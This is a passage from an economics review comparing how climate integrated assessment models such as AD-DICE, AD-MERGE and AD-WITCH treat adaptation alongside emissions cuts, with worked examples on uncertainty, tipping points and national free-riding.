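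The referee proposed comparing the model's spending for Western Europe in 2020–2025 with a 2025 study by Cortés Arbués and co-authors, which estimates adaptation investment in the EU and the UK for 2018–2022. Amirmoeini and colleagues refused, replying that the European data cover spending on extreme events such as wildfires, droughts and heatwaves, while AD-MERGE covers gradual changes such as sea-level rise and higher average temperatures. A mismatch would therefore be weak evidence about their calibration. This is a good reason not to expect the figures to match, but it also leaves the model's European spending untested against observed investment.

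Instead, they compared their costs for 2035 with those in the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) 2025 *Adaptation Gap Report*, which gives both modelled costs and finance needs.

| Billions of 2023 dollars a year, 2035 | AD-MERGE 2.0 | UNEP modelled costs | UNEP finance needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other Eurasia | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Middle East | 12 | 35 | 23 |
| Other Central and South America | 16 | 50 | 34 |
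| Other Asia | 41 | 180 | 253 |
| Africa | 48 | 38 | 51 |
| Total | 120 | 310 | 366 |

UNEP's modelled costs total about 2.6 times the AD-MERGE costs, but the UNEP figures are approximate because Amirmoeini and colleagues read them off a graph. The regions don't match exactly, and UNEP includes farming, infrastructure and ecosystems, which AD-MERGE omits. Amirmoeini and colleagues therefore put more weight on the ranking of regions, which matches the ranking by UNEP's finance needs except for Other Asia. This is a weak test, because there are only five regions and those with large populations and economies tend to have large costs in any model. UNEP's costs are also modelled, so even a close match would not show what protection costs in practice.

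The referee also objected that the model predicts the largest benefits in Africa and Other Asia, where UNEP finds a widening gap between the adaptation countries need and what they do. International public finance for adaptation in the five regions was about $21 billion a year in 2022–2023, roughly a sixth of the AD-MERGE costs for 2035. Amirmoeini and colleagues responded by stressing more consistently that their results are a benchmark and published the full calibration as a working paper.

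### Doubling and halving the cost

UNEP's adaptation costs and those in AD-MERGE differ by more than a factor of two, so a useful conclusion should at least hold when adaptation costs are doubled or halved. In the two-lever example, the cost of adaptation is 5P². The table also includes results for a steeper curve, 13.3P^3.6, which has the same exponent as AD-DICE and gives the same starting policy of m = P = 0.375.

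| Cost curve | Adaptation costs | Best m | Best P | Adaptation spending (% of GDP) | Total bill (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5P² | Halved | 0 | 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 5P² | Unchanged | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.70 | 3.75 |
| 5P² | Doubled | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 4.02 |
| 13.3P^3.6 | Halved | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 3.10 |
| 13.3P^3.6 | Unchanged | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.39 | 3.44 |
| 13.3P^3.6 | Doubled | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 3.66 |

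Some adaptation is worthwhile in every case, and the total cost is always lower than the 4.2% of GDP that mitigation alone would require. The best adaptation budget is much less certain. With the original curve, it ranges from 0.21% to 2.5% of GDP, and it rises when adaptation gets cheaper because the planner buys so much more of it.

In the first row, halving the cost of complete protection to 2.5% of GDP leads the planner to stop cutting emissions, so the case for using both measures no longer holds. With the steeper curve, the last units of protection remain very expensive even after costs halve, so the planner keeps both measures. The shape of the cost curve can therefore matter as much as its level. Diaz could base the shape for sea walls on engineering, because higher walls need bigger foundations, but the exponent in AD-DICE has no such basis.

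## Whether adaptation lowers the optimal emissions cut

Models differ on how much adaptation lowers the best emissions cut. A country that can protect itself against warming has less to gain from preventing it, so adaptation should lower the cut, as it does in the two-lever example, where the best m falls from 0.6 to 0.375. But de Bruin and colleagues reported that mitigation in AD-DICE is "essentially the same" as in DICE, which has no adaptation lever, and reached the same conclusion for AD-RICE. In both versions of AD-MERGE, adaptation delays the shift to clean energy, usually by about 20 years.

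Both results can be right because they come from different comparisons. AD-DICE and DICE both assume optimal adaptation and differ only in whether adaptation appears as a separate choice. The AD-MERGE studies compare a case with optimal adaptation to one with none.

### Why AD-DICE and DICE choose the same cut

AD-DICE splits DICE's net damages into adaptation costs and residual damages, but their total at each temperature stays almost the same. An extra degree of warming therefore costs about as much in both models, so a planner weighing that cost against the cost of cutting emissions chooses nearly the same cut.

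The fitting procedure was meant to produce this match on one temperature path, but the two models also agreed closely when de Bruin and colleagues changed the discount rate or the speed of warming without refitting. AD-DICE had only slightly less mitigation in later periods.

Removing adaptation altogether does change the cost of an extra degree. Suppose gross damages rise by one dollar while the planner keeps P at its best level. Residual damages rise by (1 − P) dollars. The planner also adjusts P slightly, but the last unit of protection costs exactly as much as it saves, so a small adjustment makes almost no difference to the total. This is an example of what economists call the envelope theorem, and it gives

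Marginal net damages = (1 − P) × marginal gross damages

With AD-DICE's fitted values, gross damages at 2.5°C rise by about 1.9% of output per extra degree. The best P is 0.325, so net damages rise by only 1.3% per degree. The planners in DICE and AD-DICE both respond to the 1.3% figure. If nobody could adapt, a planner would face the full 1.9% and cut emissions further.

The two-lever example gives the same pattern:

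| Adaptation in the model | Damages the planner starts from | Best m |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gross | 0.6 |
| Best level, hidden in the damage function | Net | 0.375 |
| Best level, chosen separately | Gross | 0.375 |

In the AD-DICE article, de Bruin and colleagues first show that the model reproduces DICE, then compare runs with and without adaptation. They conclude that the option to adapt lowers optimal mitigation. The planner then spends less on early emissions cuts, which raises the net benefits of mitigation until 2120 and lowers them afterwards.

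Models with hidden adaptation match those with separate adaptation only if adaptation is at its optimal level. De Bruin and colleagues found with AD-RICE that any other level changes the optimal mitigation path. In the two-lever example, the best m for a fixed P is 0.6(1 − P), so a society that reaches a P of only 0.2 should choose an m of 0.48. A society that overbuilds its defences to a P of 0.75 should choose an m of 0.15, and its total cost is then 4.2% of GDP, as high as with no adaptation. In *How Harmful are Adaptation Restrictions*, De Bruin and Dellink (2009) likewise found that heavy over-investment in adaptation can be very harmful, because marginal adaptation costs rise sharply.

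A damage function based only on the current temperature also can't exactly reproduce the net damages of a region with lasting defences such as sea walls, because its net damages at 2.5°C depend on what earlier generations built.

De Bruin and colleagues tentatively conclude that older IAMs' failure to model adaptation as a separate choice is no reason to reject their mitigation results. In *Will adaptation delay the transition to clean energy systems?*, however, Bahn, De Bruin and Fertel (2015) argue that real adaptation will fall short of the optimal level, so models that assume optimal adaptation may recommend too little mitigation.

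### The delay in the first AD-MERGE

Bahn and colleagues built the first version of AD-MERGE by adding adaptation to MERGE, an IAM with nine regions and a detailed energy sector. The model's planner weighs the costs of emissions cuts against the damage they prevent, so emissions can change when adaptation becomes available.

Energy-related carbon dioxide emissions peak by 2040 whether or not the planner can adapt. Without adaptation, they start to fall quickly in 2040 and reach 3.1 billion tonnes of carbon a year by 2110, the end of the model's horizon. With adaptation, the fast decline starts in 2060 and proceeds at the same speed, so emissions only fall to about 4 billion tonnes. The delay adds 0.11°C of warming by 2110. Net damages are still lower with adaptation, at 1.4% of world GDP instead of 1.9%.

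When Bahn and colleagues raised the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 3°C to 4.5°C, the delay shrank to 10 years, probably because higher damages make early cuts worthwhile even for a well-protected society. But adaptation then had a larger effect on the energy system. Nuclear and renewable energy supplied 83% of primary energy in 2100 without adaptation and 49% with it. In the standard runs, the shares were 49% without adaptation and 45% with it.

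### AD-MERGE 2.0

Amirmoeini and colleagues repeated the comparison in September 2026 with higher damage estimates and newer energy technologies. Their Baseline has no new climate policy, and its planner ignores climate damages. Two scenarios follow current policies, with carbon prices and emissions paths based on an International Energy Agency (IEA) scenario. In two others, countries meet all their announced climate pledges. Each pair has one scenario with no adaptation and one with the best possible adaptation.

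| Scenario | Warming in 2100 | Climate costs in 2100 (% of GDP) | Renewables' share of primary energy in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no adaptation | 3.6°C | about 10 | 15% |
| Current policies, no adaptation | 2.3°C | about 6 | 40% |
| Current policies, best adaptation | 2.4°C | under 2 | 32% |
| Announced pledges, no adaptation | 2.0°C | 5.2 | 55% |
| Announced pledges, best adaptation | 2.0°C | under 2 | 55% |

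Climate costs here are net damages and exclude the cost of cutting emissions. The two pledge scenarios follow the same emissions path by design, so only the two current-policy scenarios can show whether adaptation affects mitigation. In that pair, adaptation delays emissions cuts by nearly two decades.

The long delay adds only 0.1°C of warming by 2100. Some of the effect will come later, because temperature lags behind emissions and the energy system with adaptation is still using fewer renewables then. The extra 0.1°C offsets little of the benefit of protection. It adds roughly 0.3% of GDP to gross damages, judging by the difference between the Baseline and current policies, while adaptation lowers climate costs by at least 4% of GDP.

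Compared with the Baseline, current policies avoid 1.3°C of warming without adaptation and 1.2°C with it, so adaptation reduces the avoided warming by less than a tenth. By the envelope formula, adaptation that prevents two-thirds of the damage should reduce the marginal benefit of mitigation by about two-thirds, and a planner free to choose any emissions path would probably respond more strongly. The IEA carbon prices and emissions paths used in AD-MERGE 2.0 limit how far emissions can respond.

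The 2.3°C and 2.4°C results are therefore not optimal climate policies. A referee pointed out that the model had everything needed to find the best combination of mitigation and adaptation, but the scenarios were not designed to do so. Amirmoeini and colleagues agreed in their *Final Response* and left that analysis to a later study. They also describe the scenarios with and without adaptation as bounding cases. Since real societies already adapt to some extent, improving their adaptation should affect emissions less than introducing it where there was none.

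Amirmoeini and colleagues warn against using the delay to justify postponing emissions cuts, because the delay depends on more adaptation than countries are likely to achieve.

### Lower marginal damages or competition for money

Amirmoeini and colleagues explain the delay in two ways. In their results, they say adaptation lowers damages and so reduces the marginal benefit of mitigation. In their discussion, they call the delay "a clear crowd-out effect", in which spending on adaptation leaves less money for mitigation.

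Their results fit the first explanation better. The benefits of adaptation are about three times its costs, and by 2030 total climate costs, including the defences, are already lower with adaptation than without it. This leaves more money for emissions cuts during most of the delay. Investment in sea walls could reduce other spending for a few years before the benefits arrive, but this can hardly explain a delay of nearly two decades. In AD-DICE, de Bruin and colleagues included competition for money between adaptation and mitigation and found it unimportant, because spending on both is small relative to the whole economy.

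In another test, Bahn and colleagues changed the effectiveness of adaptation in the first version of AD-MERGE so that the same spending prevented 50% less or 50% more damage than in the standard case.

| Adaptation | Energy-related emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of carbon) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 |
| Less effective | 3.5 |
| Standard | 4.1 |
| More effective | 4.5 |

More effective adaptation displaces more mitigation, as expected if adaptation delays emissions cuts by lowering marginal damages. This result is not conclusive, because the planner may also spend more on adaptation when it works better, leaving less money for mitigation. A better test would give the planner the same protection for free. If emissions cuts still came later, competition for money could not be the cause.

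Adaptation could also raise emissions by making the economy richer, since a richer economy uses more energy. This effect appears to be small. In the first AD-MERGE, the world uses only about 2% more primary energy in 2100 with adaptation than without it but emits about a third more carbon, so most of the increase must come from a dirtier energy mix.

Competition for money matters more when a government has a fixed climate budget, because every dollar spent on adaptation then comes out of mitigation. In the two-lever example, the planner can take as much as it needs from the rest of the economy, and the best combination has an m of 0.375 and costs 1.4% of GDP. If the budget for both measures is capped at 1% of GDP, the best choice is an equal split, which lowers m to 0.316 and gives the same value for P. Spending the whole budget on mitigation would give an m of 0.447.

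"Crowding out" can also mean that one measure reduces the need for the other. Bosello and colleagues use the term for the fall in adaptation spending when they impose a target for greenhouse gas concentrations in AD-WITCH. The present value of adaptation spending over the century falls by 66% in OECD countries and 47% elsewhere. Mitigation removes more of the damage in OECD countries than their own adaptation would have, while the opposite is true in the rest of the world.

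### Three meanings of "complements"

Bosello and colleagues' working paper concludes that mitigation and adaptation are "complements rather than substitutes", which seems to contradict the results from AD-MERGE. But researchers use "complements" in at least three ways:

- Both measures belong in the best policy.
- Using both costs less than using one alone.
- More of one measure raises the marginal benefit of the other.

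The third is the usual meaning in economics. In the two-lever example, the first two statements are true and the third is false. The damage prevented is 6(m + P − mP), and the two measures are substitutes because the last term is negative.

Bosello and colleagues rely on the second meaning. They fix the target for greenhouse gas concentrations, so adaptation can't lead the planner to accept a higher one, and compare the cost of meeting the target with and without adaptation.

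| Present value, 2005–2100 (trillions of 2005 dollars) | Adaptation alone | Mitigation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation spending | 0 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| Adaptation spending | 7.4 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Residual damages | 36.5 | 36.1 | 29.6 |
| Total | 43.9 | 65.7 | 65.4 |

Using both measures saves only 0.4% compared with mitigation alone. The saving comes entirely from lower damages, because mitigation spending rises by about 9%. Bosello and colleagues explain that a society able to adapt can tolerate more damage and therefore more emissions, so it has to cut more to reach the same target. Bahn and colleagues instead attribute the extra mitigation to economic growth, since lower damages leave a larger economy that uses more energy. Total costs fall by $2.5 trillion outside the OECD but rise by $2.2 trillion within it.

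Adaptation alone costs far less than either policy that meets the target, so the claim that a mixture is cheaper than one measure holds only against mitigation alone, at least through 2100. The total leaves out damage after 2100, when much of the benefit of mitigation arrives, so it doesn't prove that the target is a mistake. Bosello and colleagues also note that adaptation does almost nothing to limit temperature, so it can't replace mitigation in making climate catastrophes less likely.

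In the same working paper, Bosello and colleagues describe mitigation and adaptation as mild substitutes and acknowledge that successful adaptation reduces the marginal benefit of mitigation. In the abstract of the published version, they dropped the claim that the two are not substitutes.

Mitigation and adaptation could be complements in the third sense if defences worked much better at lower temperatures. Bahn and colleagues think adaptation probably does become less effective as warming increases. In an extreme version of the two-lever example, adaptation prevents a share mP of gross damages instead of P, so it does nothing without mitigation. The marginal benefit of adaptation is 6m(1 − m), which rises from 0.96 at m = 0.2 to 1.44 at m = 0.4. Once m exceeds 0.5, more mitigation lowers this benefit because less damage is left to prevent.

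### Measures that affect each other directly

Adaptation can also change emissions directly. De Bruin and colleagues give the example of air conditioning, which protects people from heat but uses energy. They left such effects out of AD-DICE, citing a 2007 review by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that found the overall relationship ambiguous and small.

To include a link of this kind in the two-lever example, suppose that each unit of adaptation undoes 0.1 units of mitigation, so the share of warming avoided is m − 0.1P. The best P falls from 0.375 to 0.346, the best m rises from 0.375 to 0.392, and the total cost rises from 3.75% of GDP to 3.89%. The planner adapts less because adaptation now adds to warming, and mitigates more because more damage is left to prevent. If clean power stations supplied the electricity for air conditioning, most of this added warming would disappear.

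Other measures both cut emissions and help people adapt. Roof insulation reduces the energy needed to heat a house and can also keep it cooler during a heatwave. A model that counts insulation only as mitigation will undervalue it.

Mitigation can also make adaptation harder. Energy crops take up land that farmers may need when warming reduces their yields. Under current policies in AD-MERGE 2.0, biomass supplies 14% of final energy in 2100 without adaptation and 11% with it. But the model leaves out damage to agriculture and competition for land, so expanding energy crops in the model doesn't make food production harder to protect.

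## Risk, learning and catastrophe

In most of the models described so far, the planner knows the future perfectly. A real government has to choose emissions cuts and defences without knowing how far the planet will warm or how well the defences will work. Cai cites a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and a likely range of 2.5–4°C.

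This uncertainty can justify spending more on both mitigation and adaptation, or shifting money from one to the other. The outcome depends on which part of the risk each measure reduces and how long society can wait before choosing it.

### Lowering the chance of a loss or its size

In the economics of insurance, self-protection makes a loss less likely and self-insurance makes it smaller. Rewiring an old house lowers the chance of a fire, while a sprinkler limits the damage if one starts. Kane and Shogren (2000), in *Linking Adaptation and Mitigation in Climate Change Policy*, applied this theory to the climate. Mitigation works mainly as self-protection, because less warming makes severe droughts or the collapse of an ice sheet less likely, while adaptation works mainly as self-insurance. The division isn't exact, since mitigation also makes many losses smaller and a sea wall prevents some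 floods.

The two-lever example also applies to this kind of risk. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a disaster that would cost 20% of GDP. Mitigation reduces the chance to 0.3(1 − m), and adaptation reduces the loss to 20(1 − P). The expected loss is then 6(1 − m)(1 − P), the same term as before, so a planner who cares only about average costs again chooses m = P = 0.375.

A planner who especially wants to avoid very large losses might choose differently. If the planner spends 1% of GDP on making the disaster less likely and it happens anyway, the country loses 21% of GDP. Spending the same money on defences that halve the damage would limit the loss to 11%. Risk aversion therefore favours self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, but can increase or decrease spending on self-protection, which reduces its probability. This argument is weaker for climate change than for house fires,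 because mitigation also reduces the size of many losses.

### When greater risk raises both measures

Kane and Shogren separate two effects of greater risk. The direct effect usually makes a measure more useful. The indirect effect works through the other measure. For example, if greater risk also leads to more adaptation, and adaptation and mitigation are substitutes, mitigation loses some of its value.

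The two-lever example shows which effect wins. Suppose a new risk adds b to the marginal benefit of mitigation and c to the marginal benefit of adaptation, both in percent of GDP. The planner's conditions become

10m = 6(1 − P) + b and 10P = 6(1 − m) + c

Solving them gives the changes from the original policy:

Change in m = (10b − 6c) / 64

Change in P = (10c − 6b) / 64

Both measures increase only if b is more than 60% of c and c is more than 60% of b. If b is 0.5 and c is 1, for example, m falls slightly, even though the new risk has made mitigation more useful. The 60% comes from dividing 6, which represents how strongly the two measures displace each other, by 10, which represents how fast their marginal costs rise. If marginal costs rose faster, a wider range of risks would increase both measures.

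The next table adds a new risk with an expected loss of 2% of GDP and varies which measure can reduce it.

| New risk | Best m | Best P |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Only mitigation reduces it | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Both measures reduce it | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Only adaptation reduces it | 0.19 | 0.69 |

Kane and Shogren conclude that the direction depends on the facts about each risk, so theory alone can't settle it. Ingham, Ma and Ulph (2007), in *Climate change, mitigation and adaptation with uncertainty and learning*, reach a definite answer by assuming that only mitigation lowers the climate risk and only adaptation lowers the damage. In their model, greater risk always leads to more of both. The two are still substitutes in the economic sense, because a rise in the cost of adaptation reduces adaptation and increases mitigation.

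Ingham, Ma and Ulph (2013), in *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?*, tried a range of models and found one exception, in which the cost of adaptation depends on the amount of mitigation. In the two-lever example, suppose the cost of protection falls in proportion to the warming avoided, to 5P²(1 − m). Gross damages fall in the same proportion, so the best P is 0.6 at every level of mitigation. If the cost falls faster, for instance as 5P²(1 − m)², the best P is 0.6/(1 − m), which rises from 0.6 without mitigation to 0.75 at m = 0.2. The two measures are then complements.

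Sea walls could come close to this case. In Diaz's model, the main part of their cost rises with the square of their height, so a wall half as high costs about a quarter as much. But part of the height protects against storms, and emissions cuts slow sea-level rise only after a long delay.

### Choosing before the uncertainty clears

Governments have to cut emissions decades before most of the benefits arrive, and therefore before they know the climate sensitivity. Flow adaptation can wait until the harm appears. To see how this difference affects the mix, suppose gross damages in the two-lever example will be either 3% or 9% of GDP with equal probability, so that the average is still 6%.

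| When the planner learns the true figure | m | P if damages are 3% / 9% | Expected bill (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After choosing both measures | 0.375 | 0.375 / 0.375 | 3.75 |
| After mitigation, before adaptation | 0.27 | 0.22 / 0.65 | 3.55 |
| Before choosing either | 0.23 / 0.47 | 0.23 / 0.47 | 3.52 |

A planner who can postpone adaptation cuts emissions less, because the planner can still build strong defences if the bad case occurs. Nearly all of the benefit of learning comes from this flexibility. Being able to postpone mitigation as well would save only another 0.02% of GDP. However, the example favours adaptation, because it assumes that the planner can protect against almost two-thirds of the damage at short notice and at no extra cost.

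Felgenhauer and de Bruin (2009), in *The optimal paths of climate change mitigation and adaptation*, add learning about climate sensitivity to a two-period version of AD-DICE. Before the planner learns the true sensitivity, mitigation and adaptation are both lower than in a run with the same average sensitivity and no uncertainty. A wider spread of possible values changes mitigation more than adaptation, because climate sensitivity matters most in the long run.

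The direction of this result depends on what is uncertain. In another DICE-based model, with eight uncertain parameters, many of them allowing extreme values, uncertainty raises the best level of both mitigation and adaptation. Uncertainty about where damage will fall has a different effect. Bosello and Chen (2011), in *Adapting and Mitigating to Climate Change*, point out that adaptation responds to local damage, while mitigation responds to the global total. If losses are higher than expected in one region and lower in another, the total may hardly change, so the best level of mitigation changes less than the best level of adaptation. This makes mitigation the safer choice for a planner who can't predict the regional pattern of damage.

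### The value of waiting

Mitigation involves two kinds of irreversibility. A country that replaces its coal plants can't get the money back if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. But it also can't easily take back carbon dioxide it has already emitted, and this favors acting early. Ingham and colleagues show that the option to adapt weakens the case for acting early, because a society that can protect itself suffers less from past emissions. In their model, adaptation therefore makes the prospect of learning more likely to justify less mitigation now. They also reviewed numerical studies of learning and found rather small effects on current policy, though they caution that this may reflect the choice of models.

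Glanemann (2014), in *The Optimal Climate Policy of Mitigation and Adaptation*, uses a method from finance to calculate the value of waiting to invest in mitigation and adaptation. An option to buy a share gives its owner the right to buy later at a fixed price. This right is worth more when the future price is uncertain. Similarly, a government that has not yet invested can decide later with better information. A standard comparison of expected costs and benefits omits the value of being able to wait. When Glanemann includes it, the best policy puts more emphasis on adaptation.

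Part of that result comes from how Glanemann models the two measures. Mitigation is a one-off commitment to a lower emissions path, whereas the planner can start and stop investing in adaptation. Committing early is less risky if governments can revise their emissions targets, as they often do.

Lasting defences also tie up money. *Multiple Adaptation Types with Mitigation* (Felgenhauer and Webster, 2014) proposes reducing this risk with "option" investments, smaller defences that a later government can upgrade. For example, a city could build a low sea wall on foundations strong enough for a high one and pay for the extra height only if the sea rises quickly.

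Waiting and then relying on flow adaptation is dangerous if it stops working in a hotter climate. Felgenhauer and Webster tested this in their model with stock and flow adaptation by setting a level of damage above which additional flow spending achieves nothing. The planner responds mainly with more mitigation. Stock adaptation replaces very little of the lost flow adaptation even when the two are close substitutes, and when they are poor substitutes, stock adaptation also falls. Across twelve versions of the model, with and without the limit, mitigation accounts for about half or more of all climate spending over the century.

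Those runs assume that the planner knows the limit in advance. Felgenhauer and Webster expect that uncertainty about the limit would raise mitigation and stock adaptation before anyone reached it, but they leave the formal analysis to later work. They also argue for trying every kind of response early, because a society can learn some things about how well its defences work only by building them.

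### Catastrophes that adaptation can't soften

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes irreversibly, as when an ice sheet starts to disintegrate. Nobody knows exactly where these thresholds lie. Cai gives a formula that models can use for the probability of tipping in any one period:

Probability = 1 − exp(−λ(T − T*)) when T is above T*

T is the temperature, T* is the level below which there is no risk, and λ sets how much the risk rises with each degree above T*. If λ is 0.01 and the temperature is 2°C above T*, the probability is about 2% per period and 33% over twenty periods.

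An extra tonne of carbon dioxide now causes ordinary damage and makes the disaster slightly more likely, which raises the social cost of carbon. Unless the disaster makes others more likely, that cost drops as soon as the disaster happens, because there is no longer one to prevent or delay. In a model that Cai helped to build, the risks from five interacting tipping points raise the initial social cost of carbon nearly eightfold.

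Bosello, De Cian and Ferranna (2012), in *Choosing the optimal climate change policy in the presence of catastrophic risk*, added a catastrophe to AD-WITCH. Its probability rises from zero at the 2000 temperature to 16% at 3°C above it, which they describe as a conservative lower bound from recent research. The catastrophe costs every region 25% of its GDP, and adaptation can neither prevent it nor reduce the loss. Each region chooses its policy without cooperating with the others.

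The risk lowers emissions in 2100 from 84 to 58 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and warming from 3.8°C to 3.4°C. It also nearly removes the effect of adaptation on mitigation:

| Catastrophe in the model | Change in cumulative emissions cuts when adaptation is available |
|---|---|
| None | −48% |
| 10% of GDP, 16% probability | −3.4% |
| 25% of GDP, 16% probability (standard case) | −0.6% |
| 25% of GDP, 35% probability | +0.1% |
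| 99% of GDP, 16% probability | +1.0% |

Adaptation still competes with mitigation in reducing ordinary damage, but most of the emissions cuts now serve to lower the risk of catastrophe, which adaptation can't do. The percentages exaggerate the contrast, because without the catastrophe the regions hardly cut emissions at all, so 48% of those cuts is a small amount. Mitigation reduces adaptation spending by 4.5% with the risk and by 1% without it.

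A lower discount rate raises both mitigation and adaptation in this model. Placing more weight on the future increases the value of avoiding the catastrophe, which only mitigation can do, and of protecting against ordinary damage.

The emissions cuts lower the probability of catastrophe in 2100 only from 17% to 15%. Even when the catastrophe would destroy 99% of GDP, emissions level off instead of falling, because each region ignores the benefits its cuts bring to others. A single planner for the whole world would cut emissions far more. A 16% chance of losing 25% of GDP is an expected loss of 4%. If that loss is added to the two-lever example and only mitigation can reduce it, the best policy moves to m = 1 and P = 0.

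The shift toward mitigation depends on the assumption that adaptation is useless in a catastrophe. Tsur and Zemel (2015), in *Policy tradeoffs under risk of abrupt climate change*, assume instead that mitigation delays or prevents the abrupt event and that adaptation limits the damage when it comes. The risk can then justify more of both, as in the two-lever example when both measures reduce the new risk. The better assumption depends on the event. An ice sheet that takes centuries to melt leaves time to move cities inland, but a sudden loss of rainfall over a major farming region might leave little time to adapt.

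### Policies that respond to what happens

In 2022, researchers in Milan combined risk, learning and both kinds of adaptation in one version of DICE. The speed of warming, the size of damages and the effectiveness of adaptation are uncertain in their model. They developed policies on 100 scenarios and tested them on 1,000.

They started with static policies, which set all future emissions cuts and adaptation spending in advance. Some had the best results for a single expected future, and others had the best average result over many possible futures.

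| Futures used to design the policy | Adaptation as a separate choice | Warming in the test |
|---|---|---|
| One | No | Median passes 2°C around 2050 |
| One | Yes | Median can reach 3°C |
| Many | No | Median peaks at about 1.8°C |
| Many | Yes | Overshoots 2°C |

A planner who designs policy for many possible futures cuts emissions more, because some of those futures are very bad. Adding adaptation as a separate choice more than cancels this effect. The planner then puts much of the extra effort into defences and delays emissions cuts.

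The researchers then replaced the fixed plans with rules that respond to events. In each five-year period, a rule sets emissions cuts, saving and both kinds of adaptation spending based on the current temperature, carbon dioxide concentration, recent damages, and the state of the economy and its defences. They searched for rules that did well on six goals: welfare, the probability and extent of warming above 2°C, and the costs of mitigation, adaptation and residual damages.

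The responsive policies reduce warming above 2°C by 30–50% compared with static policies that give the same level of welfare. One compromise policy brings emissions to zero between 2045 and shortly after 2050 and keeps median warming well below 2°C. Compared with the static policy that maximises welfare, it costs the equivalent of only 0.06% of consumption.

Under this compromise policy, adaptation spending varies far more between scenarios than emissions do. Emissions reach zero around 2045 if the climate responds strongly and a little after 2050 if it responds weakly. When adaptation doesn't work at all, the planner still invests heavily in it at first, because weak defences are hard to tell apart from unexpectedly severe damage. Spending drops to zero once the planner has enough evidence that adaptation is ineffective.

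The faster emissions cuts are consistent with the two-lever example, in which learning lowers mitigation, because the policies have different goals. The Milan researchers chose their compromise partly for its chance of staying below 2°C, and better-timed adaptation frees money for early emissions cuts. The tiny difference in welfare also suggests that very different emissions paths can produce almost the same welfare in this model, so adding a temperature goal reduces welfare only slightly.

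The 30–50% figure is relative to a government that never changes its plans. Real governments revise theirs, so they have less to gain. Delay also removes the advantage. If emissions stay at their 2020 level for another ten years, responsive policies do no better across the six goals than static policies that start on time.

### Double counting and the 3°C result

Median warming of 3°C is surprising next to AD-DICE, where making adaptation a separate choice left mitigation almost unchanged because net damages stayed the same. In the Milan model, the planner cuts emissions much less once adaptation is a separate choice, which suggests that adding it lowered net damages. The lower net damages are correct only if the damage estimates exclude adaptation; otherwise, the model counts some protection twice.

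The model uses two kinds of damage estimate. One comes from a synthesis of published studies, which include very different amounts of adaptation. The other is based on how yearly weather affects economic growth and includes little more than short-term responses, so the risk of double counting adaptation is lower.

Felgenhauer and Webster partly defend adding adaptation to damages like those in DICE. They argue that such damages include what people do on their own in response to prices, but not additional protection by governments, so a model could add public sea walls without double counting. But the Milan model takes its adaptation equations from Agrawala and colleagues, whose flow adaptation consists largely of private measures.

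The two-lever example shows how much difference this could make. If the damage estimate contains no adaptation, adding it correctly lowers the best m from 0.6 to 0.375. If the estimate already assumes the best protection level, P = 0.375, damages are 3.75% of GDP instead of 6%, and the best m is 0.375. Treating the 3.75% as gross damages and adding adaptation again wrongly lowers m to 0.273. The 3°C result probably lies between these extremes, with more of the error in the scenarios that use the synthesis. The researchers could measure the error by scaling the damages up to gross levels before adding adaptation and rerunning the model.

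Double counting matters less for the 30–50% reduction, because the static and responsive policies face the same damages and can use the same adaptation measures. It could change the size of the gain, but there is no obvious reason why it would make static policies outperform responsive ones.

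## When each country chooses for itself

A country keeps the benefit of building a dyke but shares the benefit of closing a coal plant with the rest of the world. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of harm, of which $10 falls on the country that emits it. A government that cares only about its own citizens will pay up to $10 to avoid the tonne, although the world would gain from any cut costing less than $100. It can also free-ride, benefiting from other countries' emissions cuts while making few of its own.

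Economists therefore call mitigation a global public good and adaptation a private good, where "private" means that one country gets the benefit. Most of the models above find the optimal policy for a global social planner, who counts all $100 of harm, so they leave out the conflict between national and global interests.

### Adaptation that crosses borders

The contrast is a simplification, because many defences are public goods within a country, so governments usually have to provide them. Mendelsohn, in *Efficient adaptation to climate change*, doubts that they will always do so efficiently, because political pressure can push them towards the wrong projects. But a sea wall protects only one country's coast, so a national government at least has a reason to build it.

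Some adaptation helps people abroad. Farmers in one country can plant a drought-resistant wheat bred in another, and a storm forecast is useful to every country in the storm's path. Adaptation can also harm neighbours, as when a country fills a new reservoir from a river that other countries share. Pickering and Rubbelke, in *International Cooperation on Adaptation to Climate Change*, conclude that the benefits of adaptation go mainly, but not only, to individual countries and the communities within them. Most models in this literature assume that adaptation benefits only the country that undertakes it.

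### Ten countries with two levers

The two-lever example shows how much the difference matters. Divide its world into ten equal countries, each controlling a tenth of global mitigation. Country i chooses its own mitigation effort, mᵢ, and its own protection level, Pᵢ, to minimise its own bill as a percentage of its GDP:

Bill of country i = 6(1 − m)(1 − Pᵢ) + 5mᵢ² + 5Pᵢ²

Here m is the average of the ten countries' efforts. If country i raises mᵢ by one unit, m rises by only a tenth of a unit, so the country saves 0.6(1 − Pᵢ) instead of the 6(1 − P) that a global planner would count. It still gets the whole benefit of its own protection. Its two conditions are

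10mᵢ = 0.6(1 − Pᵢ) and 10Pᵢ = 6(1 − m)

The countries are identical, so they all make the same choice, and the conditions give m = 0.025 and P = 0.585. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no country can do better by changing only its own policy.

| Policy | m | P | Bill (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, no adaptation | 0.6 | 0 | 4.20 |
| Each country for itself, no adaptation | 0.06 | 0 | 5.66 |
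| Cooperation, with adaptation | 0.375 | 0.375 | 3.75 |
| Each country for itself, with adaptation | 0.025 | 0.585 | 4.14 |

When countries act alone, mitigation almost disappears, but adaptation prevents most of the resulting increase in costs. Adaptation saves 1.52% of GDP when countries act alone, compared with 0.45% when they cooperate. It therefore reduces the gain from cooperating from 1.46% of GDP to 0.39%. Countries that act alone have about the same residual damages as cooperating ones (2.43% of GDP against 2.34%), but they spend 1.71% of GDP on defences instead of 0.70%.

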